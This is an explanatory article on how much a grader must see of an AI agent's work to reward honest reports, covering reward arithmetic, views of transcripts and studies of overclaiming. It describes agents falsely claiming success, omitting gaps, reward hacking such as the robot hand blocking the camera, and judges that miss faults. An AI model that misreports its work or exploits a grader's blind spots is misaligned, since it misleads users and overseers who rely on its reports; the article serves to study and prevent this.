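# Information parity between a trained agent and the grader that rewards it

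## Agents, graders and the record of a task

Information parity requires that whatever scores an AI agent's work during training have the same information about that work as the agent. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or fills in web forms, then writes an account of what it did and whether it succeeded. During training, a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

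Graders often see only part of an agent's work. A grader that reads only the closing statement cannot tell a true claim of success from a false one in the same words, so it may reward both. The obvious remedy is to show the grader more. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this solves, and giving the grader "the same information" as the agent can mean more than one thing.

### How a score changes behaviour

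OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which documents a training service the company is winding down, describes the basic loop. The platform takes a prompt, samples several responses from the model and runs a grader that gives each response a number, the reward. It then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward does not include an explanation of what was good or bad about the response.

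For an agent, the reward often arrives once, after the last step. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of a widely used method, GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ is the reward of attempt $k$, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $A^{(k)}$ is the attempt's advantage. If four of five attempts score 1 and the fifth scores 0, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and the failed one has −2.

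The algorithm applies that one number to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote during the attempt. The reasoning, commands and closing statement therefore all become more likely or less likely together. If an attempt fails, ends in a false claim of success and still scores 1, the update makes the false claim more likely too. If every attempt in a group earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so this kind of training can act only on differences that the grader detects.

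### The record and the view

The record is the full trajectory of one attempt: the task, the agent's reasoning, its actions, what it observed, and its closing statement, or report. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the record a "transcript" and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. If the agent never checks the database, its record doesn't show whether the reservation exists.

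The view is whatever part of the record, and of the environment's state, reaches the grader. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives the idea a compact notation. A record is

$$\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a)$$

where $g$ is the user's request, $a$ is the final reply, and each step $s_t$ contains a thought, a tool call and an observation. A judge receives a view $V(\tau)$. For a judge of the final message, $V(\tau) = (g, a)$, and all the steps in between drop out. If two records produce the same view, a judge with nothing else to go on has the same chance of approving either.

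Mohammadi tested this at a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled every case correctly, and a program then inserted single faults into copies of its runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters, given only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types. It flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those types and none of 100 clean runs.

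The instruction accounts for part of the improvement. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs was 69 percentage points, compared with 100 when it was told to check each step. The faults were also artificial, and their mix differs from what a real agent would produce. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the steps, because without them no instruction could have helped the model detect those four types of fault.

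### Kinds of grader

In its guide to evaluation, Anthropic divides graders into code, models and people, and notes that each evaluates some portion of the transcript or the outcome. The guide isn't about training, but training and evaluation share tools, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses the same set of graders for both.

For open-ended work, the grader that takes the fewest resources is a language model that reads only the agent's final message. It needs no access to the agent's environment and can grade answers that have no single correct wording, but it cannot check the agent's account of events against what happened.

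A full-record judge also reads what happened during the task. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, uses one for coding tasks. A language model reads the entire interaction and scores the quality of the process from 0 to 1, based partly on whether the agent wrote tests that reproduce the fault and whether it heeded failures. This score supplements the test result, which cannot distinguish a robust repair from a lucky one.

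Many judges fall between these two. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge sees the user's task, the agent's tool results, and the final answer. It separately judges the answer's quality, its faithfulness to the tool results, and whether those results contained enough evidence for the task. An answer that honestly reports a tool failure can therefore count as faithful even though the task remains undone.

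A program can grade a task by checking the environment's end state instead of the agent's account. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks drawn from real Python projects, runs the project's tests on the finished code. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench compares the final state with the required one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The agent's report cannot raise that score, whether it is false or candid. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) sorts 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench's public leaderboard by their closing messages. All of the runs scored 0, though the agent claimed success in 616 and acknowledged in 753 that it had not completed the task. The rest were ambiguous.

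A grading program can also check too little. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the rate in the source rows is 78%. A program that checks only whether the file exists will pass the report, and a language model judging the document as a whole may pass it too. The paper proposes recomputing the rate from the source. *VeriCUA* (2026) takes a related approach for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its judge can probe the environment the agent left behind before deciding whether the agent succeeded, and the verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

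The work that made this style of training popular used people as graders. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five. People could not watch everything the agent did, so the researchers trained a second neural network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Anything the clips did not show was missing from the evidence the second network learned from.

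### The robot hand

The best-known early case of an agent exploiting a grader's view comes from the same project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators saw a flat picture from one angle, in which a manipulator in front of an object looks much like one grasping it.

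The robot could have learned this without any notion of an evaluator, because hovering in the line of sight earned approval and training made it more frequent. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

Researchers had anticipated the general problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imagined office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and covers the mess with something it cannot see through. The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning an easy solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. The robot hand later became a standard example, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a collection of around 60 such behaviours. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*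 (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the fault to what the evaluators could observe. If people see only part of the situation, they cannot work out from it how good a behaviour is, and no reward fitted to their judgements will recover that information. The paper classes this as a tractable problem that better methods could address without abandoning human feedback.

The robot wrote no report, but its position in the picture served the same purpose as a sentence from a language-model agent. Sentences are much easier to produce than convincing camera angles.

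### Misreports, mistakes and admissions

A misreport is a report that contradicts what the agent did or observed. The definition does not depend on intent, so misreports can be counted by comparing reports with the record, without settling whether a language model can lie.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test. It defines overclaiming as a final response that claims an action or a level of completion that is contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. Its clearest example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. That claim is a misreport even if the delivered work is correct.

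An honest mistake looks the same to the user as a lie, but the record of the task is different. Suppose that a shopping agent submits an order, sees a confirmation page and reports that it placed the order, but the shop's system contains no such order. (Anthropic notes that WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks the shop's system for this reason.) The report is false but agrees with everything the agent observed. Penalising it might teach the agent to check more carefully, but it would not correct a contradiction between the report and the record.

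An agent can also do bad work and report it accurately. One of Advani's examples is a customer-service agent that fails its task and closes with "I'm unable to apply that override." A developer who wants to know which attempts to trust has good reason to want more reports like this, but a grader that scores only the finished work doesn't reward them.

Advani identified "false success" by comparing the agent's claim with the state of the database, so his 616 cases can include honest mistakes as well as misreports. Smyth and colleagues came closer to measuring misreporting alone. They gave twelve models file-review tasks and checked from the tool calls whether at least one distinctive line of every file had reached the agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs, at least one file failed this check. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those incomplete runs, or 52.8%, and left the gap unmentioned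 in another 213. Such omissions mislead the user without contradicting the record. The balance between false claims and omissions varied by model. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%.

These measurements were made on finished models, several of them in wide use in 2026. They show that misreports are common on ordinary tasks where nobody told the agent to deceive, but not which training rewards, if any, produced the misreports.

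### A running example

The later arguments use a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a coding agent to repair a program until all 20 of its tests pass. The agent succeeds in 60% of attempts. In the other 40%, it runs the tests, sees 19 pass and one fail, and runs out of time. It can then admit the failure or claim that all 20 tests pass. Because the agent has seen the test fail, the claim would be a misreport, not an honest mistake.

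A success report that the grader accepts earns a reward of 1. An admitted failure earns 0.2, since the developer wants some incentive for candour but does not want failure to pay as well as success. A success report that the grader rejects earns nothing. Four graders might score a failed attempt in which the agent claims success:

| Grader | What it sees of the failed attempt | Evidence of the failed test |
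|---|---|---|
| Report only | The statement that all 20 tests pass | None |
| Report and code | The same statement and the finished program | Indirect: the fault is in the code, but the grader has to find it |
| Whole record | Every command and its output, including the test run with 19 passes and one failure, as well as the report | Direct: the same output that the agent saw |
| Fresh run of the tests | The report and the result of running the 20 tests again on the finished program | Direct: a new result, with no sign of what the agent saw |

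The first grader cannot distinguish a failed attempt with a false report from a successful attempt with a true one. The second could catch the fault by reading the program closely, which takes more work as the program gets larger. The third also has the line that shows whether the attempt succeeded, but may have to find it in a very long log.

The fresh run exposes the false claim without any reading of code or logs, provided that the test fails again. It cannot establish that the claim was a misreport, because an agent that never ran the tests and wrongly guessed that they would pass would leave the same result. The grader also has to read the report, because a check of the end state alone would give the same score to an agent that admitted the failure and one that denied it, and neither would receive the 0.2 for candour.

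## What it means for a grader to have the same information as the agent

The phrase "the same information as the agent" covers four different things: having access to the agent's record, seeing the environment's true state, knowing what the agent worked out, and being able to use any of this. In the coding example, the phrase might therefore describe either the grader that reruns the tests or the grader that reads the whole record.

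### Four kinds of parity

Access is the simplest to arrange. The developer gives the grader everything the agent read, did and wrote, so the grader has the same evidence as the agent, with the same gaps. *DiagEval* (2026) studies agents that test software by operating its graphical interface. When such an agent cannot complete a task, either the software is defective or the agent missed a route that works. The log of one failed attempt may be consistent with both explanations, and then reading it more closely will not show which is correct. The paper's method returns to selected points in the run and tries other routes, which produces new evidence about the software.

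The agent may see the environment's true state better or worse than the grader does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models an agent that sees the full state and a human evaluator who sees only part of it. In one example, the agent installs software and can discard error messages. An evaluator who sees no error message cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or tried the installation, failed and discarded the message. The grader can also see more than the agent, as when a developer queries a database that the agent had no permission to read.

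An agent may also reach conclusions that appear neither in its output nor in the environment. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from an explanatory website that covered AI alignment, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands over only a few of the squares. The overseer has the puzzle and those squares, but cannot tell whether they belong to a complete solution. Even an overseer smarter than the agent has this trouble, because any solution it finds will probably be a different one. A comment below the page points out that this case is easy to fix, because the overseer can reward the agent for showing its full solution. Knowledge parity would require the grader to have everything the agent knows that bears on how good the work is.

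Capacity is harder to pin down. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with intercepted messages in code. By the usual mathematical measure the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing. The paper therefore measures information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that a particular reader can use:

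$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest error without $X$. For a grader, $X$ would be the view and $Y$ whether the report is true. The same log can therefore be highly informative to one grader and nearly useless to another.

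None of the other kinds of parity gives a grader this capacity. In the simulated support desk described earlier, Mohammadi also tested a smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters. It had the full record and the same instruction to check each step, but it flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Access to the record was plainly not enough here, though with only one small model and one prompt, the experiment cannot show how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the prompt.

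The same gap appears with the environment's state. A grader with the finished program has all the relevant state but may be unable to find a fault that occurs only when two operations overlap. If the agent adds its conclusion that the two operations can never overlap, the grader has that conclusion too but still cannot determine whether it is right.

### Access parity, exactly

Let $I(\tau)$ stand for everything the agent saw and did in an episode $\tau$, and $V(\tau)$ for the grader's view of that episode. Access parity holds if there is a function $f$ such that, for every episode that could occur,

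$$I(\tau) = f(V(\tau))$$

A grader has the same information as the agent when the grader's view of an episode is enough to compute exactly what the agent saw and did. Two episodes that look identical to the grader must therefore have looked identical to the agent. The definition can include or exclude the agent's private reasoning text, which some developers deliberately withhold from graders.

The grader's view can take a different form from the record, as long as the record can be reconstructed from it. A compressed log qualifies, and so does a list of commands if rerunning them always gives the same output. A summary normally does not, because many different episodes fit the same summary. A grader that sees the answer key as well as the record still has access parity.

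In this definition, "could compute" means could compute in principle. A log written in a breakable code would satisfy the definition even if no existing grader could break the code, so access parity has to be kept separate from the grader's capacity to use what it can access.

### Noisy evidence and Blackwell's ordering

The definition of access parity works well for logs and files, where the grader either has the agent's evidence or does not. It works less well for noisy evidence. A test may sometimes pass on a broken program, and the grader may have run a different test from the agent's. Comparing such sources requires a way to rank them by how much they reveal.

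The statistician David Blackwell developed a way to compare sources of information in the early 1950s. He called a source an "experiment" if its output depends, with known probabilities, on the true state of affairs. One experiment ranks at least as high as another if its output can be blurred or partly deleted, without looking at the true state, so that it has the same probabilities as the other's output. The lower-ranked source is called a "garbling" of the higher. Blackwell proved that one source is a garbling of a second exactly when every decision maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, does at least as well with the second as with the first.

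The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contain an example that fits the coding agent. Suppose that a program is equally likely to work or to be broken, and that an unreliable test gives the right result three times out of four. The agent runs the test twice and sees both results. The grader sees only the first result, so its evidence is a garbling of the agent's.

| The two results | Probability if the program works | Probability if it is broken | Chance that it works, given these results |
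|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 9/16 | 1/16 | 90% |
| One of each | 6/16 | 6/16 | 50% |
| Both fail | 1/16 | 9/16 | 10% |

If the grader earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the second result does not raise its expected score. The grader is right 75% of the time with one result. When it has two, they agree in 5/8 of cases, and the grader is then right 90% of the time. In the other 3/8 it can only guess, so its overall accuracy is still 75%.

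With different stakes, accepting a working program earns 1, accepting a broken one loses 4 and rejecting earns 0. Accepting is then worthwhile only if the program is more than 80% likely to work. A single pass makes it 75% likely, so a grader with one result should reject everything and earns 0. Two passes make it 90% likely, so accepting earns 0.5 on average. Since two passes occur in 5/16 of cases, a grader with both results earns about 0.16 per program. A source ranked higher in Blackwell's ordering is never less useful than one ranked lower, but it may be no more useful for a given decision.

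Many pairs of sources can't be ranked. A test for crashes and a test for wrong answers each catch faults that the other misses, so which is better depends on the faults the developer cares about. For such cases, *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points to deficiency, the mathematician Lucien Le Cam's measure of how far one source falls short of dominating another.

Access parity always gives the grader a source that ranks at least as high as the agent's, because recovering the agent's information from the grader's view is a noiseless garbling. But a higher-ranked source does not guarantee access parity. Suppose the agent runs the unreliable test once, while the grader runs a better one that is right nine times in ten. Flipping the grader's result at random in 3 cases out of 16 would produce a source exactly as accurate as the agent's, so the grader's test ranks higher. The grader's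 test is a better guide to whether the program works, but it does not show which result the agent saw. If the agent reports "the test passed when I ran it", the grader cannot tell whether that is true.

The grader would still benefit from seeing the agent's weaker test result. If the two tests err independently, a program that passes the grader's test is 90% likely to work, and learning that it failed the agent's test lowers that probability to 75%.

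Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show in *Comparisons of Signals* that one source of information is better than another for every decision, whatever else the decision maker knows, exactly when each of its outputs either reveals the true state or includes the other source's output. A developer therefore has two reliable ways to make the agent's own evidence redundant, either by having the grader run a check that establishes the answer or by showing it what the agent saw.

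Blackwell's comparison treats the sources of information as fixed, but an agent in training can change a source by changing what it writes to the log. Holmström's informativeness principle, a related result from the economics of pay, covers evidence that depends on a worker's effort. Even there, it matters whether the worker can manipulate the evidence.

### The separation condition

Access parity is a stronger condition than honest reporting requires. To judge one statement about an episode, a grader needs only information that differs between episodes where the statement is true and episodes where it is false, not enough to reconstruct the whole episode.

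For a claim $c$, let $T_c(\tau)$ be 1 if the claim is true in episode $\tau$ and 0 if it is false. A view separates the claim if, for any two possible episodes that end with the same report,

$$T_c(\tau) \neq T_c(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; V(\tau) \neq V(\tau')$$

The condition is restricted to episodes with the same report because, if an agent always told the truth, its reports alone would distinguish good episodes from bad ones, and a grader that read only the reports would seem well informed. The condition has to hold when the agent writes "all 20 tests pass" in both a good episode and a bad one.

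A grader can check a customer-service agent's claim that "the refund was issued" with only the agent's report and one row of the payments database, showing the order number, amount and status. That is a tiny part of the information the agent may have had, since it may also have read the customer's messages, a policy document and an order history before acting.

In Mohammadi's support desk, comparing the final state with the required one catches some faults but not others. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the authorised amount in its reply. The reply was the same as in a correct run, but the comparison catches every such case. It cannot catch an agent that issues a correct full-price refund without first confirming that the customer was eligible, because the money ends up in the same place either way. To check the claim "I confirmed eligibility first",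 the grader needs evidence from the agent's steps.

Access parity guarantees separation for claims that concern only what the agent saw and did, because the view determines whether those claims are true. It doesn't guarantee separation for claims about the world, as with the flight-booking agent that never checks the airline's database.

Comparing runs of the same task can also reveal failures of separation. In *Agentic Commerce World*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which software agents buy and sell, and ran ten models on 200 tasks each. Of the 2,000 runs, 861 did not earn full credit. In 99 of these, the final state of the market matched that of a run of the same task that did earn full credit. A grader that sees only the final state cannot reject any of the 99 without also rejecting a run that earned full credit.

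Showing the grader the agent's public actions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the grader saw only the last action, 54 such matches remained. When it saw the full sequence of actions, 45 remained, because the sequence omitted the market's decisions to allow or refuse each action. None remained when it saw the complete record, but only because the scoring rules used that record as evidence. Fan and colleagues counted shortfalls in the work, not false reports, and their count does not estimate how often an actual grader errs. It also covers only matches that happened to occur among these runs.

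### Hard cases

Developers often hide some tests from an agent so that it cannot fit its program to them. Suppose the agent passes all 20 visible tests, reports this and declares the program correct, and then five hidden tests fail. The declaration was false, but it was an honest mistake, because the agent did not have the hidden results that the grader has. A grader with only those results could not establish that the mistake was honest, and neither could a fresh run of the tests. The grader can tell that "the program is correct" is false when the hidden tests expose the fault, but it cannot check the agent's claim "I saw all 20 tests pass".

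Truncation usually comes from a length limit. Suppose a test run prints 5,000 lines, the agent reads them all, and the grading software passes on only the first 500. If the only mention of the failed test is on line 4,980, both access parity and separation fail. If the software kept the last 500 lines instead, access parity would still fail, but separation would hold for the claim that all tests passed. Sometimes the agent's own tools cut the output before the agent reads it. The grader can then have perfect access parity even though neither has seen line 4,980.

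If the agent and the grader can both open a 10,000-line log but only one of them can read it, they meet every condition so far except capacity. Blackwell's ordering does not capture this difference, because it assumes that whoever receives the evidence makes the best possible use of it. The measure proposed by Xu and colleagues does capture it. Under that measure, a short program that pulls the failed tests out of the log can create usable information for a grader that would have missed them, even though it adds no information in the usual mathematical sense, since the lines were already there.

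A grader can miss faults even in short runs. In some of Mohammadi's runs of about six steps, the reply ended with an invented sentence, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though the record mentioned no subscription. The 14-billion-parameter judge checked that run step by step and passed it, although it had caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

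On long tasks, an agent can also lose access to its own earlier steps, because the surrounding software may drop or summarise them to stay within the amount of text the model can process at once. If an agent deletes a backup at step 3, loses the record of that step, and reports at step 400 that it deleted nothing, a grader with the full record has more information than the agent. The report is a misreport because it contradicts what the agent did, even though the agent no longer had the evidence. Smyth and colleagues' test for overclaiming might not count it, because the test looks for a contradiction with the agent's own context. To distinguish forgetting from concealment, the grader would also need to see the text available to the agent when it wrote the report. Penalising the forgetful agent could still be useful if it learns to keep notes.

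Reports about the agent's own reasons are the most difficult to check. "I chose this library because it is faster" may match the agent's written reasoning word for word and still misdescribe what led to the choice. Arbital describes a simplified case in which an agent should produce a random string of characters. The overseer wants to rule out strings made by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, to an input with a particular opening. A string made this way looks like any other, so the overseer cannot check the claim "I picked this at random" by examining the string.

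Showing the grader the agent's thoughts might help, but only if the grader understands enough about how the agent thinks to interpret them. Two episodes from a language model could have identical records, including the reasoning text, even though different computations inside the network produced the choice. A grader that sees only the record could not distinguish these episodes, so it would need a way to elicit latent knowledge, meaning information the model has but has not written down.

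## The argument that a grader who sees less rewards false reports

If a grader cannot tell a false success report from a true one, training on its scores should make false reports more common. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the grader's view.
2. Some failed attempts give the grader the same view as a success, provided the agent falsely reports success.
3. The false report is easier to reach than a real success.
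4. Training finds the behaviour that pays.

Like the robot hand, the agent need not know that a grader exists. Simple arithmetic is enough to show how the premises combine and where they can fail.

### Pay-offs in the coding example

The coding agent repairs the program in 60% of attempts and earns 1 for an accepted success report, 0.2 for an admitted failure and 0 for a rejected success report. If the grader accepts all true reports, an honest agent earns on average

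$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

An agent that claims success every time earns $0.6 + 0.4q$, where $q$ is the share of false success reports that the grader rewards as true (its false-acceptance rate). The two rates below for a grader that reads the code are illustrative.

| Grader | False-acceptance rate | Always claiming success | Reporting honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 100% | 1.00 | 0.68 |
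| Report and code, missing three faults in ten | 30% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Report and code, missing one fault in ten | 10% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Whole record, read correctly | 0% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

After a failure, a false claim earns an average reward of $q$ and an admission earns 0.2, so lying earns more whenever the grader accepts more than one false claim in five. A grader can accept some false claims and still favour honesty.

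The report-only grader cannot fix its problem by changing the size of its rewards. Suppose it knows that only 60% of attempts succeed, so it gives every success report a reward of 0.6. A false claim still earns 0.6, while an admission of failure earns 0.2. If the grader lowers the reward for a success report to 0.2 or less, the agent gains nothing by lying, but it also gains nothing by repairing the program, because a success earns no more than an admitted failure. To reward success without rewarding the false claim, the grader needs some evidence that differs between them, even if it collects that evidence only in occasional random audits.

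Under the report-only grader, an agent that always repairs the program and says so also scores 1.00, so the rewards alone don't favour lying over getting better at the job. The agent learns to lie because that requires changing only one sentence, whereas repairing the remaining 40% would require learning a good deal about programming. Once the agent claims success every time, every attempt scores 1.00, so training no longer improves its repairs.

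Training can penalize honesty more than the averages suggest. Suppose that, out of five attempts at one repair, three succeed, one fails and falsely claims success, and one fails and admits it. The report-only grader gives the admission a reward of 0.2 and each of the other attempts 1. Under the GRPO formula, the admission then has an advantage of −2, and the other attempts, including the false claim, have +0.5. The developer's 0.2 reward for candour makes no difference in this group, because the formula rescales rewards within each group and would produce the same advantages if the admission had earned 0.

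If the grader reads the test log and scores the false claim 0, the advantage is +0.81 for each success, −0.99 for the admission and −1.44 for the false claim. Training now discourages both the admission and the false claim, but it discourages the false claim more, so on average admissions become a larger share of the failures.

### When a partial view is enough

The argument does not apply to every grader that sees less than the agent. A grader that reruns the 20 tests sees almost nothing of what the agent did, but as long as the tests give the same result each time, it can tell whether the claim that they all pass is true. The second premise therefore fails for this claim, and the conclusion does not follow.

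The premise can still hold for other claims in the same report. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for agents that say they reread their changes before finishing. A fresh test run contains no evidence about rereading, so an agent that never rereads can collect the bonus by saying that it did. The developer therefore has to check, for each claim that affects the reward, whether the grader's evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one.

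A formal result gives reason to expect such gaps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that leaving terms out of the reward or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes usually doesn't make it unhackable. The report-only reward in the coding example is hackable because switching from honest reports to constant claims of success raises it from 0.68 to 1.00, while the reward the developer intended falls from 0.68 to 0.60.

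It can also be hard to get a false report accepted. A grader that reads the program closely will accept a false claim only if the remaining fault is difficult to find, and writing a program with a well-hidden fault may be no easier than writing a correct one. A grader that sees only the report can't look for the fault, so the agent only has to write the false claim.

### When the scoring rule ignores the report

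A grader may have all the evidence it needs and still give the agent no incentive to report honestly. For example, a grader that reruns the tests and rewards only passes gives a failed attempt 0 no matter what the agent reports.

Even this indifferent rule could bias an agent's reports. Honest admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts, which score below average, while true success claims appear in the attempts that score well. The training algorithm reinforces or discourages all the text of an attempt together. An agent that has not learned to tie its closing statement closely to the test result might therefore drift towards claiming success, even though lying earns no extra reward.

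Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained models with a reward that was based on the complete record but did not specifically target honesty. Each model played a professional whose private work log described a serious mistake or deliberate wrongdoing. A user who saw only the consequences asked what had happened. A reward model trained to score helpfulness and safety read the work log, the agent's reasoning and its answer.

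A separate language model then judged how often the answers were deceptive. Training on the reward model's scores changed the rate from 88% to 93% for Gemma-3-4B, from 81% to 77% for Qwen3-4B and from 69% to 31% for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but these figures don't support that claim for the role-playing task. They show that training can leave a lot of deception in place even when the reward model reads the full record.

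### A judge that appears to catch faults

The second premise can be hard to check from a judge's detection rate, as Mohammadi's customer-support study shows. The study had 100 clean episodes and 300 with one inserted fault, 50 for each of six types. Mohammadi measured paired discrimination, which is a judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean originals. For the reply-only judge, this was zero on the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. Its detection rates of 34% to 76% reflected its tendency to flag certain kinds of reply. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent referred a case to a person because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that could be inserted only into refund cases therefore seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi reran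 the same prompt on newer software, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

If a developer used this judge's verdicts as a reward, an agent that refunded money without checking eligibility would earn the same average reward as one that checked first. If skipping the check also saved time, the reward would not offset that advantage. The same model separated all of these faults from clean runs when it checked each step, but it was tested on only 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

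These were mostly faults of procedure, so the result does not carry over directly to false reports. The type most like a misreport was a reply with an invented promise added at the end. On these replies, the step-checking judge had a paired discrimination of 0.18, against 0.16 for the judge that read the reply alone. The step-checking judge accepted 41 of the 50 invented promises, even though it had the full record. With that false-acceptance rate of 82%, lying would still greatly increase the agent's expected reward in the coding example.

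The study has one author, one simulated support desk and two small models as judges. Its inserted faults also leave fewer traces in the reply than real ones. Mohammadi let the 14-billion-parameter model act as the agent in 60 further episodes, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all cases where the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 episodes and 18 of the other 47. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47.

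On this small sample, reading only the reply worked about as well as checking the steps. The comparison is rough because the same model was both agent and judge, and the checker could not detect two of the six types of fault. Still, it suggests that agents' replies often contain signs of their failures. If a developer trained an agent against the reply-only judge, replies without those signs would receive the highest rewards, and the signs might gradually disappear.

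### When training does not find the false report

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. Suppose the coding agent makes a false claim in one of every 10,000 failed attempts. A training run with 1,000 failed attempts then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim. A run with a million failed attempts would contain about a hundred, and the grader would give each of those attempts a high score.

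What an agent tries depends on its earlier training. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit that the group built to study how models learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected. They suspect the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the habit much more readily.

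An agent may also have a chance to mislead its grader and apparently not take it. In *StraTA* (2026), the agent judges its own steps against a strategy it has written, and those judgements form part of its reward. It could exploit this by appearing to follow the strategy without making progress. GPT-5.5 audited 200 episodes from each of two simulated environments without seeing the self-judgements. It classed most as fully reliable and found no confirmed deception. Deception could still occur in about 1.5% of episodes without appearing in a sample of 200, and a language model may miss some cases, but the result is evidence against the idea that exploitation is inevitable.

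Many training methods also hold a model close to its earlier habits by charging it for departures from them. One study that describes such a charge is by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, who trained chatbots to give shopping advice. The model maximises the expected value of

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives that response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. At the optimum, the odds of a false claim over an admission equal the original odds multiplied by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the difference in reward.

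In the coding example with a report-only grader, $d$ is 0.8. If the agent initially lies in 1% of its failed attempts, the optimal rate of lying rises to only about 5% when $\beta$ is 0.5, but to about 97% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Honest habits can thus persist despite a reward for lying, but only if the developer penalises departures from them heavily enough. The same penalty would slow the learning of useful new behaviour.

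There are many examples of training reinforcing whatever behavior earns a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them habitually, presumably without having planned to.

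Instructing a trained model not to cheat may do little to undo what it has learned. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a 2025 model exploited flaws in a task's scoring in 80% of attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat" and fell to 70% when it included "Please do not reward hack." It rose to 95% when the prompt included an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

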